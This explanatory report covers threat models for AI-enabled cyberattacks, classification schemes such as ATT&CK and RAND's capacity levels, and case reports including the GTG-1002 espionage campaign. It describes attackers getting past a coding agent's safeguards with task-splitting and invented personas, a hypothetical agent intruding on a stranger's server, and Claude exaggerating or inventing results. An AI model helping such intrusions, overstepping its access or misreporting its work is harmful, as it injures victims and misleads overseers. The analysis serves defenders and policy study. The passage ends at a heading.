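# Threat models for AI-enabled cyberattacks, from individual misuse to catastrophic risk

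## What a threat model is and how AI enters a cyberattack

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, network or device without permission, usually to steal information, destroy it or stop the system from working. Criminal groups and state-backed attackers now use general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, for parts of that work. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence for this to be strong. The potential harm is harder to judge because it depends on who is using the model, what else they can do and what they target. People who protect computer systems organise these questions with a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack, with what capability, against what target and with what harm.

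Threat modeling predates concerns about AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *threat modeling* defines it as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side of whatever needs protection, from a single piece of data to a whole system. AI developers have since adopted it. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, advises companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to start from the worst outcomes they can foresee and write scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses used, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. These details fit under four headings: actor, capability, target and harm.

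### A ransom attack in four parts

A criminal might use ransomware to encrypt a company's files, then demand money to unlock them. Encryption scrambles the files so that only someone with the right key can read them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners note in the *#StopRansomware Guide* that attackers now often copy the data first and also threaten to publish it, which is known as double extortion.

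Suppose the actor is a group of four people who want money and have little preference about whom they take it from. Their capability is modest. They can write a plausible email and rent ransomware, but they could not find a new flaw in well-made software. The target is a furniture maker with two hundred staff, an outdated remote-access server, and backups on the same network as everything else. The harm is ten days without production, after which customer records are put up for sale.

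A threat model keeps these parts separate because one can change while the others stay the same. If the company moves its backups offline, the criminals' ability and motive don't change, but the attack does much less harm. CISA recommends this step because many kinds of ransomware search for accessible backups and delete or encrypt them. Offline backups don't prevent the theft of records, though, so a threat model that listed only "locked files" under harm would understate the company's risk.

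NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* describes the attacker slightly differently, by capability, intent and targeting. Intent in NIST's sense belongs with the actor in the four-part version. The guide also adds likelihood, which it splits into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack, once started, does damage. For the furniture maker, the first is high because ransom gangs try many firms, and the second depends largely on the old server and the backups. NIST leaves open how to combine the two into one figure. It also warns of "threat shifting", in which attackers respond to a defence by waiting, spending more, changing their method or choosing another target. A threat model therefore goes out of date as attackers adapt, sometimes to a defence that worked.

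### The stages of an intrusion

An attack of this kind is a sequence of steps that security specialists call a kill chain or attack chain. *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a British leaflet for organisations, lists the steps as survey, delivery, breach and affect. MITRE ATT&CK is the best known of the more detailed catalogues, but these four stages are enough to follow most cases: finding a target, getting in, moving through the network and doing harm.

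The gang first looks for companies with a weakness it knows how to use, or for the names and habits of staff who might open an email. It then has to get in, and CISA's list of common ways to do so includes three that would suit this gang. One is phishing, a message or website that tricks someone into giving up a password or running a harmful file. Another is a password the gang has already stolen or bought. The third is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in its setup that an attacker can use.

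An exploit is the code or method that turns a vulnerability into access, and a patch is the software maker's correction. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so even a careful company is exposed. Most companies, however, are exposed because they have not installed a patch that already exists. Until they do, anyone who studies the patch announcement can work out what to attack. The furniture maker's server is missing such a patch, so a gang that could never find a zero-day can still get into it.

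The first machine the attackers reach seldom holds what they want. They look for more passwords and for other machines that accept connections from the one they control, until they reach the files and the backups. NIST observes that attackers can reach some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others, and that analyzing the whole chain is therefore more useful than listing single flaws. For example, a file store with a weak password may matter very little until an attacker is inside the network. The attackers copy the records and run the ransomware only at the end. Ransomware is a kind of malware, which is software written to damage a system, disrupt it or get into it without permission.

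The Frontier Model Forum tells developers to look for bottlenecks in the attack chain, the stages where attackers get stuck, because help at a stage that attackers already find easy adds little. For example, a gang whose phishing emails already work but which then gets lost inside the network gains little from a model that writes better emails, but may gain a great deal from one that guides it through the network.

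### Uplift and autonomy

AI can enter at any of these stages. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes "uplift", where AI collaborates with a human attacker, from "autonomy", where AI is the main operator.

Uplift is the increase in what a human attacker can do, or how often, because of AI. A person stays in charge, while the model helps with tasks such as drafting an email in good German, fixing broken code, or explaining an error message. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have an ordinary alternative, such as the internet alone. A model that repeats what a search would find gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Uplift may allow a beginner to carry out an attack that was previously out of reach, or an experienced criminal to attack fifty companies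 instead of five. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to weigh small gains for many novices against a large gain for one attacker.

Autonomy is the degree to which an AI system carries out an attack without human direction. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. A language model on its own only produces text, so to act as an agent it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to chain steps. The scaffold passes the model a goal. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This may continue for hundreds of rounds. The same model can do much more with a good scaffold than with a poor one. Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which outside researchers used scaffolds to draw out more hacking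 ability than the developer's tests had measured before release. Strictly speaking, the capability in a threat model therefore belongs to the model and its scaffold together.

Since autonomy comes in degrees, one attack can involve both routes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that people still did the strategic thinking. They broke an operation into manageable pieces and stepped in when the AI system lost track of what it had done or failed to recover from a simple error. Nobody had reported a real attack that ran from start to finish without them. That description was soon out of date. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had described incidents involving what the agency calls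 agentic offensive frameworks, which are in effect scaffolds that developers built for authorised security testing and attackers then adopted. In December the agency published a further post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

AI can make attacks faster and cheaper without creating new kinds of attack. In the November post, the NCSC added that none of the weaknesses under attack were novel and that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already obtain. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said earlier that month that AI has not "invented new ways to attack us" but allows attackers to find and use long-tolerated flaws on a far larger scale (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a section of its annual review, the agency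 judged that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

Of the four parts, AI therefore enters mainly through capability, but the other three change too. If an attack that used to take a week of a criminal's time now costs a few pounds, firms that were too small to be worth attacking become worthwhile targets, and people who lacked the skill to carry out attacks may become actors. Total harm can then rise substantially even if no single attack is worse than before.

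How much of the capability an attacker can use depends on the model. Companies that run models on their own computers try to prevent harmful use with safeguards (refusals, filters and account checks), and they can also cut a customer off. Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs. Bengio and colleagues point out that such malware is easy to disrupt because the provider can suspend the attacker's account. But a filter strict enough to stop attackers from finding flaws to exploit will often obstruct defenders too, because they need much the same help to find the flaws they want to fix.

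An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that make it work, are public, so anyone can run it outside the developer's control. An attacker who does so has no account that can be suspended, and no company sees the requests. Liu and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, showing that openly released models made up about a third of all use there in late 2025. The attackers in the NCSC's November account relied on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to closed ones. Resale also weakens account checks, because the user is not the person who signed up. A threat model therefore needs to specify how an attacker gets access to AI, as well as whether they have it.

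### Five categories of attack

Attacks that use AI fall into five categories.

| Category | Who carries it out | What marks it out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person, skilled or unskilled | No organisation behind the attack |
| Criminal group | Several people working together | Profit, through ransom, theft or fraud |
| State | A government's staff, or people acting for it | Political or military aims, such as spying and sabotage |
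| Catastrophic | Any attacker | Harm to a whole society or economy, such as many deaths or very large losses |
| Unintended AI attack | An AI system | An intrusion into a target that no person meant to attack |

An attacker's capability limits the harm it can do, but within that limit the harm depends on what the attacker wants and what the target is like. The categories in the table are therefore not a ranking by danger. One person can do great harm. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's precedents for catastrophic attacks include the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that a single graduate student released in 1988. A state may only read one diplomat's email for a year, which does far less harm than a ransom attack on a hospital. Highly skilled state groups could cause the worst damage, but the Forum notes that they may gain less from AI in the short run and may be more mindful of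 international norms.

The first three categories also overlap. Bengio and colleagues describe underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, so a person working alone can buy some of a group's capabilities.

"Catastrophic" describes a level of harm, unlike the other terms in the list, which describe the attacker. A ransom attack that spread until a country's hospitals stopped working would be both criminal and catastrophic. Arguing that such an event is likely requires showing both that somebody is able to start it and would do so, deliberately or carelessly, and that the damage would spread that far. Evidence about attackers is relevant to the first point but barely to the second.

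The fifth category has no human attacker. For example, a company might set an agent to work on a practice network, and the agent, when it meets an obstacle, might get into a stranger's server and continue from there. Nobody chose that victim. Bengio and colleagues define a cyberattack as a "malicious attempt" to gain access, so this episode would not count as one, even though the server's owner has suffered an intrusion.

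Older definitions are broader, but they still don't quite fit an AI agent that attacks without anyone intending it to. In NIST's glossary entry *threat source*, one definition covers both malicious people and unintended or unavoidable situations, such as natural disasters, technical failures and human error. A straying agent resembles a technical failure because it is unintended, but it acts like an intruder, for example by finding a weak password and using it. This combination makes likelihood hard to judge. NIST's risk guide bases the estimate on intent, capability and targeting for hostile threats, and on historical evidence and other data for other threats. An unintended AI attack has no hostile intent to assess, and there is little history to draw on. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers' safety frameworks distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards that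 arise from a model's abilities.

Evidence about one category does not carry over easily to another. Researchers could learn a good deal about criminal groups from a thousand recorded ransom cases, but almost nothing about a national blackout or an AI agent that enters the wrong network by accident. Each of the five categories therefore needs its own account of what evidence supports it and who is planning for it.

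## How existing schemes classify attacks and attackers

Most evidence about AI and cyberattacks is already labeled. A security company lists the techniques it saw in an intrusion, a government assigns the incident a severity level, and an AI developer describes attackers of a certain rank. These labels come from schemes that different people built for different purposes, and none matches the five categories exactly. Some schemes sort attacks by technique, and others by the attacker's resources, the damage or the role AI played.

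Applying all the schemes to one case shows how they differ. In September 2025 an espionage group, probably Chinese, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations. According to MITRE's ATT&CK entry on the case, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the operators split their attacks into small tasks and used invented personas to get past the model's safeguards. The agents then carried out the tasks with minimal human involvement.

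### Sorting by technique

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three researchers at the American defence company Lockheed Martin, brought the kill chain into computer security in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). Their version has seven steps:

1. Reconnaissance: choosing and studying a target.
2. Weaponisation: preparing the harmful file or code.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
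4. Exploitation: using a vulnerability to run it.
5. Installation: leaving something behind that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control: setting up a channel for orders.
7. Actions on objectives: stealing, altering or destroying what the attacker came for.

The kill chain was designed for defenders who faced the same spies again and again. An attacker needs every step to work, so a defender who breaks one step stops the attack, and also learns from the failed attempt what to look for next time. *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, an essay on the April 2026 release of ATT&CK, argues that new tools may finally make stopping attacks this way practical.

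The spy campaign fits the seven-step chain easily. The AI agents scanned the targets, wrote an exploit, used it on an internet-facing system, created a hidden account and collected data. But the steps would look the same if people had typed the commands, so the chain does not distinguish AI-run attacks from human-run ones.

ATT&CK is much more detailed. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, groups attackers' techniques by tactic, which is the goal a technique serves, such as getting in or stealing passwords. Many techniques have sub-techniques. For example, phishing is a technique for getting in, and a phishing email with a harmful attachment is a sub-technique. Rees warns students in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* that the order of the tactics is only a rough guide, because attackers skip some and return to others. Every entry has an ID number, so defenders can compare what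 one company saw with what another company's software can detect.

The number of tactics depends on the version. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of accounts it had banned, used version 18, which had 14 tactics. Version 19 had 15 because MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Stealth covers attackers who hide while the security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers those who switch the tools off or damage them. The current version, 20, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Smaller catalogues cover mobile phones and industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines.

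MITRE's entry for the spy campaign lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Only one, obtaining AI as a tool, is specific to AI. Another, Generate Content, covers material that a person or a model might have written. The rest are ordinary techniques, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and finding passwords in files. The notes to 23 of the 26 mention Claude Code, but a reader can't tell from the ID numbers alone that an agent did the work.

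Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in the same campaign. Their list includes logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting services inside the network and packing up stolen data, none of which is on MITRE's list. Careful analysts can therefore get different totals from the same case, so small differences in technique counts between attackers probably mean little.

### Sorting by the attacker's resources

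Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the operational capacity levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They wanted to work out how well AI companies must protect their models' parameters from theft, so they needed to specify which thieves a given defence should stop. Each level describes an operation by the people, time and money behind it.

| Level | Comparable effort | Budget | Examples |
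|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One skilled person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on minor targets |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
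| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred people with varied skills for a year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups; many intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | A thousand people, years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

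The levels rank operations, and one organisation can run operations at several levels. A cheap phishing campaign is not an OC4 operation, even when a state agency runs it.

The spy campaign is hard to classify. Its probable sponsor suggests OC4, but its operators relied on a commercial coding agent and open-source security testing tools, which suggests a lower level. Neither is clearly wrong, because the scale measures effort in people and months, and an agent does work that used to take both. If three people with agents achieve what ten professionals would have achieved in the same time, their operation is "comparable" to OC3 in capability but closer to OC2 in staffing. Anyone who uses the levels for AI-enabled attacks has to say whether they mean capability or staffing.

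### Sorting by severity

Governments sort incidents by damage to decide who should respond. Britain's NCSC introduced six categories in 2018. Category 6 covers an attack on an individual, which the local police would normally handle. Category 3 includes attacks with a serious impact on a large organisation, and category 2 includes those with a serious impact on central government, essential services or a large share of the population. Category 1 is a national cyber emergency, which means sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Ministers lead the response to these emergencies.

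The White House issued the American schema in 2016 alongside Presidential Policy Directive 41, an order on how federal agencies divide the work after an incident. Its scale runs the other way, from level 0, an event of no consequence, to level 5, an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives. At level 3, an incident is likely to have a demonstrable effect on matters such as public safety or national security. It then counts as "significant", and the agencies form a joint group to manage it. Officials also record the attacker's observed actions and apparent aims, so an incident can receive a high rating even if the intruder has only gained a foothold.

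A spy campaign against thirty organisations has no single rating on either scale. Under Britain's scheme, the attack on a ministry that lost sensitive files might fall in category 2, the attack on a large chemical company in category 3, and the attack on an organisation that kept the agents out much lower. The ratings also don't depend on whether the attackers used AI. That is reasonable for a minister deciding whom to send, but it means a rise in severe incidents is not by itself evidence about AI.

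### Sorting by the role of AI

Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) for policymakers and AI researchers well before chatbots could write working code. They expected AI to expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper, to introduce new threats, and to change the typical character of attacks, making them more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. In cybersecurity, they argued, attackers had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring an attack to one, and automation would ease that trade-off. The spy campaign is close to what they described, because the agents studied each target's network separately at about thirty organisations.

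The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written mainly for governments, sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It treats cyberattacks as malicious use, so the spy campaign belongs in that category. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server by accident would be a malfunction, which the report covers separately from the evidence on hacking.

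The most detailed of these schemes is Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, which the British security company published in 2026 for defenders who need a quick label when an incident comes in. It separates attacks that use AI from attacks on AI, and divides the use of AI by how much the model does:

- In an AI-generated attack, a model produces something, such as a phishing email or a piece of code, and a person takes over from there.
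- In an AI-augmented attack, a model helps while the attack is running. One example is LameHug, malware that queried a language model for its next commands on machines belonging to the Ukrainian government.
- In an AI-orchestrated attack, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps.

Sophos puts the spy campaign in the last group and calls it the fullest documented example so far. But one operation can fit more than one group, so a label describes part of an operation more reliably than the whole. Sophos divides a single series of attacks on Mexican government bodies between AI-generated and AI-orchestrated, because the attacker used models to write tools at some points and to run parts of the intrusion at others. An agent can also take over halfway, after a person has broken in manually.

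MITRE keeps a separate catalogue of attacks on AI, called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) says MITRE started it because older models of cybersecurity do not fully capture the ways into a system that AI creates. ATLAS borrows most of its layout from ATT&CK and adds tactics for gaining access to a model and for preparing an attack on one. The spy campaign mostly falls outside ATLAS because the thirty victims lost ordinary data from ordinary networks, but ATLAS does cover the first step, in which the operators tricked Claude Code into helping them.

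The distinction between attacks that use AI and attacks on AI matters for incident statistics. Sophos gives the example of a claim that "AI-related incidents" have risen by 300%, which is meaningless if the figure combines phishing emails written by a chatbot with coding agents that installed a poisoned software package.

### What the schemes can express

Set against the five categories, the schemes cover the following.

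| Scheme | Individual, criminal group and state | Catastrophic | Unintended AI attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | Does not separate them | No measure of harm | The steps may fit |
| ATT&CK | Only through its lists of known groups and campaigns | Types of damage, without a scale | The techniques fit, but the entries assume an adversary |
| OC1 to OC5 | Roughly, with overlaps | No measure of harm | No place |
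| UK and US severity scales | Do not separate them | The top level comes closest | The US scale can rate it; the UK wording is less clear |
| Brundage, Avin and colleagues | No fixed classes | No scale | Outside the definition of malicious use |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No fixed classes | No scale | Under malfunctions, apart from cyberattacks |
| Sophos | Does not separate them | No measure of harm | No place |
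| ATLAS | Does not separate them | Types of damage, without a scale | No place |

Neither the schemes that classify attackers nor those that classify damage define a catastrophic attack. The large numbers in RAND's OC5 level describe an attacker's resources, not the harm an attack causes. The Morris worm, the work of one graduate student, would rank near the bottom of RAND's scale despite the damage it did. A top severity rating is a better guide to harm, but Britain's category 1 can apply to an attack that kills one person, and laws on catastrophic risk set their own thresholds.

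Existing schemes cover unintended AI attacks less well. The closest-sounding category in Sophos' taxonomy is "agent-initiated compromise", in which a coding agent installs a poisoned package while doing its job. That is a different event, because a criminal poisoned the package and the agent's owner is the victim. The American severity schema can rate an unintended AI attack, because the directive defines a cyber incident as an event that endangers computers or networks, whether or not anybody meant harm. But officials would have to leave the attacker's intended result blank.

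### The dispute over what ATT&CK leaves out

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues argued that ATT&CK misses what makes the most dangerous attackers so dangerous. ATT&CK had no ID for an AI system chaining the stages of an attack together on its own, deciding during the attack where to go next, or carrying out its decisions without human intervention.

The main example in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is a spy campaign that used 30 techniques. The median among the accounts Anthropic had studied was 16, but dozens of attackers it rated as medium-risk used about as many techniques as the campaign, and several low-risk ones used more. Anthropic nevertheless gave the campaign 100 out of 100 on its own risk scale. In the company's view, the scaffold around the model set the campaign apart. The report adds that the agent needed human input only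 at a few key moments.

The risk score is weaker support for the argument than it appears, because one of its three components is how much the model contributed to the harm. An operation that hands most of its work to a model will therefore tend to score highly regardless of its other features. However, the argument does not depend on the score. MITRE's own treatment of the spy campaign suggests that an intrusion may be assigned the same list of ID numbers whether a team of people or an AI agent carries it out.

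Defenders of the existing approach reply that this is how the catalogue should work. In *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), the Russian security company Positive Technologies says that MITRE catalogues behaviour rather than tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. Hermes Codex's *CTI Analysis* gives a similar account of MITRE's position. On this view, an AI agent is like extra staff or longer working hours, which make an attacker more dangerous but are not ATT&CK techniques. Anthropic's data give the view some support, since all 13,873 actions it recorded fitted existing entries.

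Companies that sell detection software make the practical case. According to Vectra AI's *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, an intruder can be detected when an account connects from the wrong place or reaches a system it has never used before, whether the intruder is a person or an agent. Prophet Security's *The Truth About AI Cyber Attacks* notes that an agent can use only the access paths that exist, so tight permissions limit it as they would limit anyone. Both companies have an interest in telling customers that current products still work, but their reasoning is sound within its scope. Victims also can't observe the model's decisions, which are made on the attacker's side, and MITRE already warns in its entry on obtaining AI that much of this activity takes place out of the target's sight.

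Speed is still important, though. Grable, who runs security operations at Foresite, agrees that "the threat got faster, not smarter" but considers detection by technique necessary but insufficient. He advises defenders to watch the tempo and order of events as well. Ten alerts in four minutes may call for an automatic shutdown, while the same ten over three weeks would call for an investigation, and defenders cannot tell the two cases apart from a list of techniques. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), an October post by Google's threat analysts about the agentic offensive frameworks that the NCSC also described, goes further and refers to "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions".

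The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they want the catalogue for different purposes. A company choosing what to detect on its own network can manage with the present entries plus some measure of tempo. Someone trying to judge how dangerous an attacker is, or how many victims one operator can handle at once, needs to know whether an agent ran the operation. Guru and colleagues propose categories that cut across the matrix and mark behaviour linking many techniques, rather than one more technique. MITRE could accept that orchestration is not a technique and still record it, for instance as a standard field in each campaign entry showing how much of the work an agent did.

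Anthropic said in June that it was discussing the matter with MITRE. MITRE's additions to the catalogue are the clearest public sign of its thinking. Version 19, which came out before Anthropic made its argument, added Generate Content, *Query Public AI Services* (an entry for attackers who use chatbots to research their targets) and the spy campaign itself. In October, version 20 added the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and what MITRE calls AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques. Rees lists direct and indirect prompt injection as two of the new entries. In prompt injection, the target is an AI system, and the attacker slips it instructions to make it do what the attacker wants. MITRE does not mention chaining or decisions by an AI in its summary of the release.

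ATLAS has grown too, from 84 techniques in November 2025, by Sophos' count, to roughly 101 in the May 2026 release, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. At least one entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Generate Malicious Commands*, covers AI as a weapon, used by attackers who have a language model write commands as they go. But ATLAS still focuses on attacks on AI. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes lateral movement, the spread from one machine to others, as moving through the victim's "AI environment", and it treats agents as valuable targets because they often hold more permissions than ordinary users.

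ATT&CK currently records orchestration only in the prose descriptions of campaigns. Anyone who wants to count the campaigns that an AI agent largely ran has to read all 61 descriptions in the current version.

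## Reported attacks by criminals and states that used AI

A campaign description in ATT&CK usually begins as a case report, in which a company or government agency describes what it found when investigating one operation. Case reports are the most direct public evidence that attackers use AI, but some attackers got much further than others. Some only prepared, by studying targets or writing malware. Others carried out an intrusion, meaning they got into a victim's system. The most serious outcome is a physical effect outside the computers, such as a pump stopping.

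Six public cases, ordered roughly from the smallest operation to the largest, compare as follows.

| Case | Attacker | Preparation | Intrusion | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware for sale, 2025 | One person in Britain | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Data extortion, 2025 | One criminal | Yes | Yes; at least 17 organisations potentially affected | None reported |
| Zero-day, 2026 | Criminals working together | Yes | None confirmed | None reported |
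| Espionage campaign GTG-1002, 2025 | Probably a Chinese state group | Yes | A handful, out of about 30 targets | None reported |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Not named | Yes | Some access to controllers; no count | Possible, but none confirmed |
| FBI warning, December 2026 | Not named | Yes | Yes, including data theft; no count | None reported |

### A ransomware seller with little skill

From at least January 2025, someone in Britain sold ransomware on criminal forums. Prices ran from $400 for the ransomware alone to $1,200 for a tool that disguises harmful programs, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the difficult parts, including the encryption and the code that hides from security software. The seller told Claude what to build, advertised the products as being for education and research, and dealt with customers.

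Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written working ransomware without the model, because they seemed unable to build the complicated parts or fix faults alone. That is a reasonable reading of the conversations, though people sometimes ask a model to do work they could do themselves. Anthropic saw the ransomware on sale but named no buyer or victim, and it is unknown whether anyone used it to lock files.

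Another case in the same report has a little evidence from outside Anthropic. A Russian-speaking developer who already knew Windows well used Claude to write malware. Within two hours of Claude producing the code, samples appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files for malware. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and Britain, which Anthropic took as a possible sign that the malware was in use. They could also have come from the developer, since malware writers sometimes upload their own work to see whether it is detected.

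### The extortion campaign of August 2025

In the main case in that report, which Anthropic labels GTG-2002, a criminal broke into organisations and used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. Unlike in double extortion, the criminal did not also encrypt the files. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 according to one part of the report, but occasionally exceeded $500,000 according to another.

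The agent searched thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped the criminal break in and spread, and sorted the stolen files. It also used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal supplied the aim, a standing set of preferred methods, and a cover story about authorised security testing.

It is less clear how much the criminal decided, because Anthropic has described this in two ways. In August 2025 the company wrote that Claude had made both strategic and tactical decisions, including which data to take. Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it contrasted the extortion case with a newer one and said that in the extortion case people were "very much in the loop", directing the operation. Both accounts may be true if Claude proposed options and the criminal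 chose, but the first makes the attack sound more autonomous.

The harm is also hard to measure. Anthropic did not name the victims or state whether any of them paid, and the ransom notes in its report are simulations. It concluded that the attacker had obtained health records, financial data and government passwords. Anthropic believes one operator with an agent can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. Seventeen organisations in a month is consistent with that, but Anthropic does not compare this figure with what a skilled extortionist managed before.

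Later cases were larger. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several attackers whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. One broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Others took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. In an attack on an energy company, the attackers claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers at customers' homes. Such control could have physical effects, but Anthropic reported it only as the attackers' claim.

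### The zero-day of May 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes several prominent criminals who were planning together to attack a large number of systems at once. They had a zero-day exploit for a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web page, but they may never have used it. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password skip two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that many sites require after the password.

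Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. Its published evidence is the style of the code, which had a textbook layout, tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. The group does not believe that Google's own model, Gemini, was involved, and it did not say which model was.

These clues are much better evidence that a model wrote the script than that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google argues that a model also found the flaw because it was a logic mistake, in which a programmer had written an exception that contradicted the security rule. Ordinary scanning tools, which look for crashes and similar faults, tend to miss such mistakes, and language models are comparatively good at noticing them. But experienced human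 reviewers are also good at noticing them, and the evidence in the report doesn't rule out that a person found this one.

No mass attack followed. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably got in the way, and that the software's maker has issued a patch. Only preparation for an attack was observed. SiliconANGLE called the exploit the first confirmed case of its kind, but Google made a weaker claim, that it was the first zero-day exploit the group had found in an attacker's hands and believed to be AI-made.

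### GTG-1002 and the 80 to 90 percent estimate

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the 2025 spy campaign that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. Investigators confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, but Guru and colleagues gave the campaign the maximum risk score. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but did not publish its evidence.

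The operators chose the targets and built the scaffold. The Claude agents did most of the rest, including sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in before the agents moved from studying a target to attacking it, before they used stolen passwords to get further into its systems, and before they took data out. In one example from Anthropic, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

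Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace of the activity and the number and pattern of requests. It did not explain how it turned these observations into a percentage, which depends heavily on the unit used. An agent that sends several requests a second will account for nearly all the requests, even if a person makes every important decision. Measured by time, the operator's share in the company's two worked examples is between 1 and 14 percent. Anthropic also estimated the human contribution at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", which covers more than tactical work if it includes choosing targets and building the scaffold. The estimate is best read as meaning that the agents did most of the hands-on work, not as a figure to compare with percentages from other campaigns.

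Security researchers outside Anthropic complained as soon as the report appeared that it contained no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers had used, so other defenders could not check the account against their own records. They also doubted that the campaign was much of an advance, because most of the intrusions failed and hackers had used automated tools for decades.

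The complaint about indicators is fair, and it applies to the attribution as well as the percentage. Anthropic's own findings partly support the doubt about significance. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its output. In November 2025, Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The low success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has published the same group's success rate without AI. A spy agency may also be satisfied with five successful intrusions in thirty attempts if the failed attempts took almost no money or effort.

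The method had spread by September 2026. Anthropic had seen it in every class of attacker it investigated, and frameworks that anyone could download reproduced much of the scaffold. One example was a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. The human operators mainly refined the automated workflows when needed. The attackers copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government body in North Africa.

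That case is better supported than GTG-1002. Anthropic published technical indicators for it, and Microsoft had already described in July the part of the operation in which the attackers used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices. The two companies had different information about the attackers, and the facts they reported overlap.

### Siemens controllers and the summer of 2026

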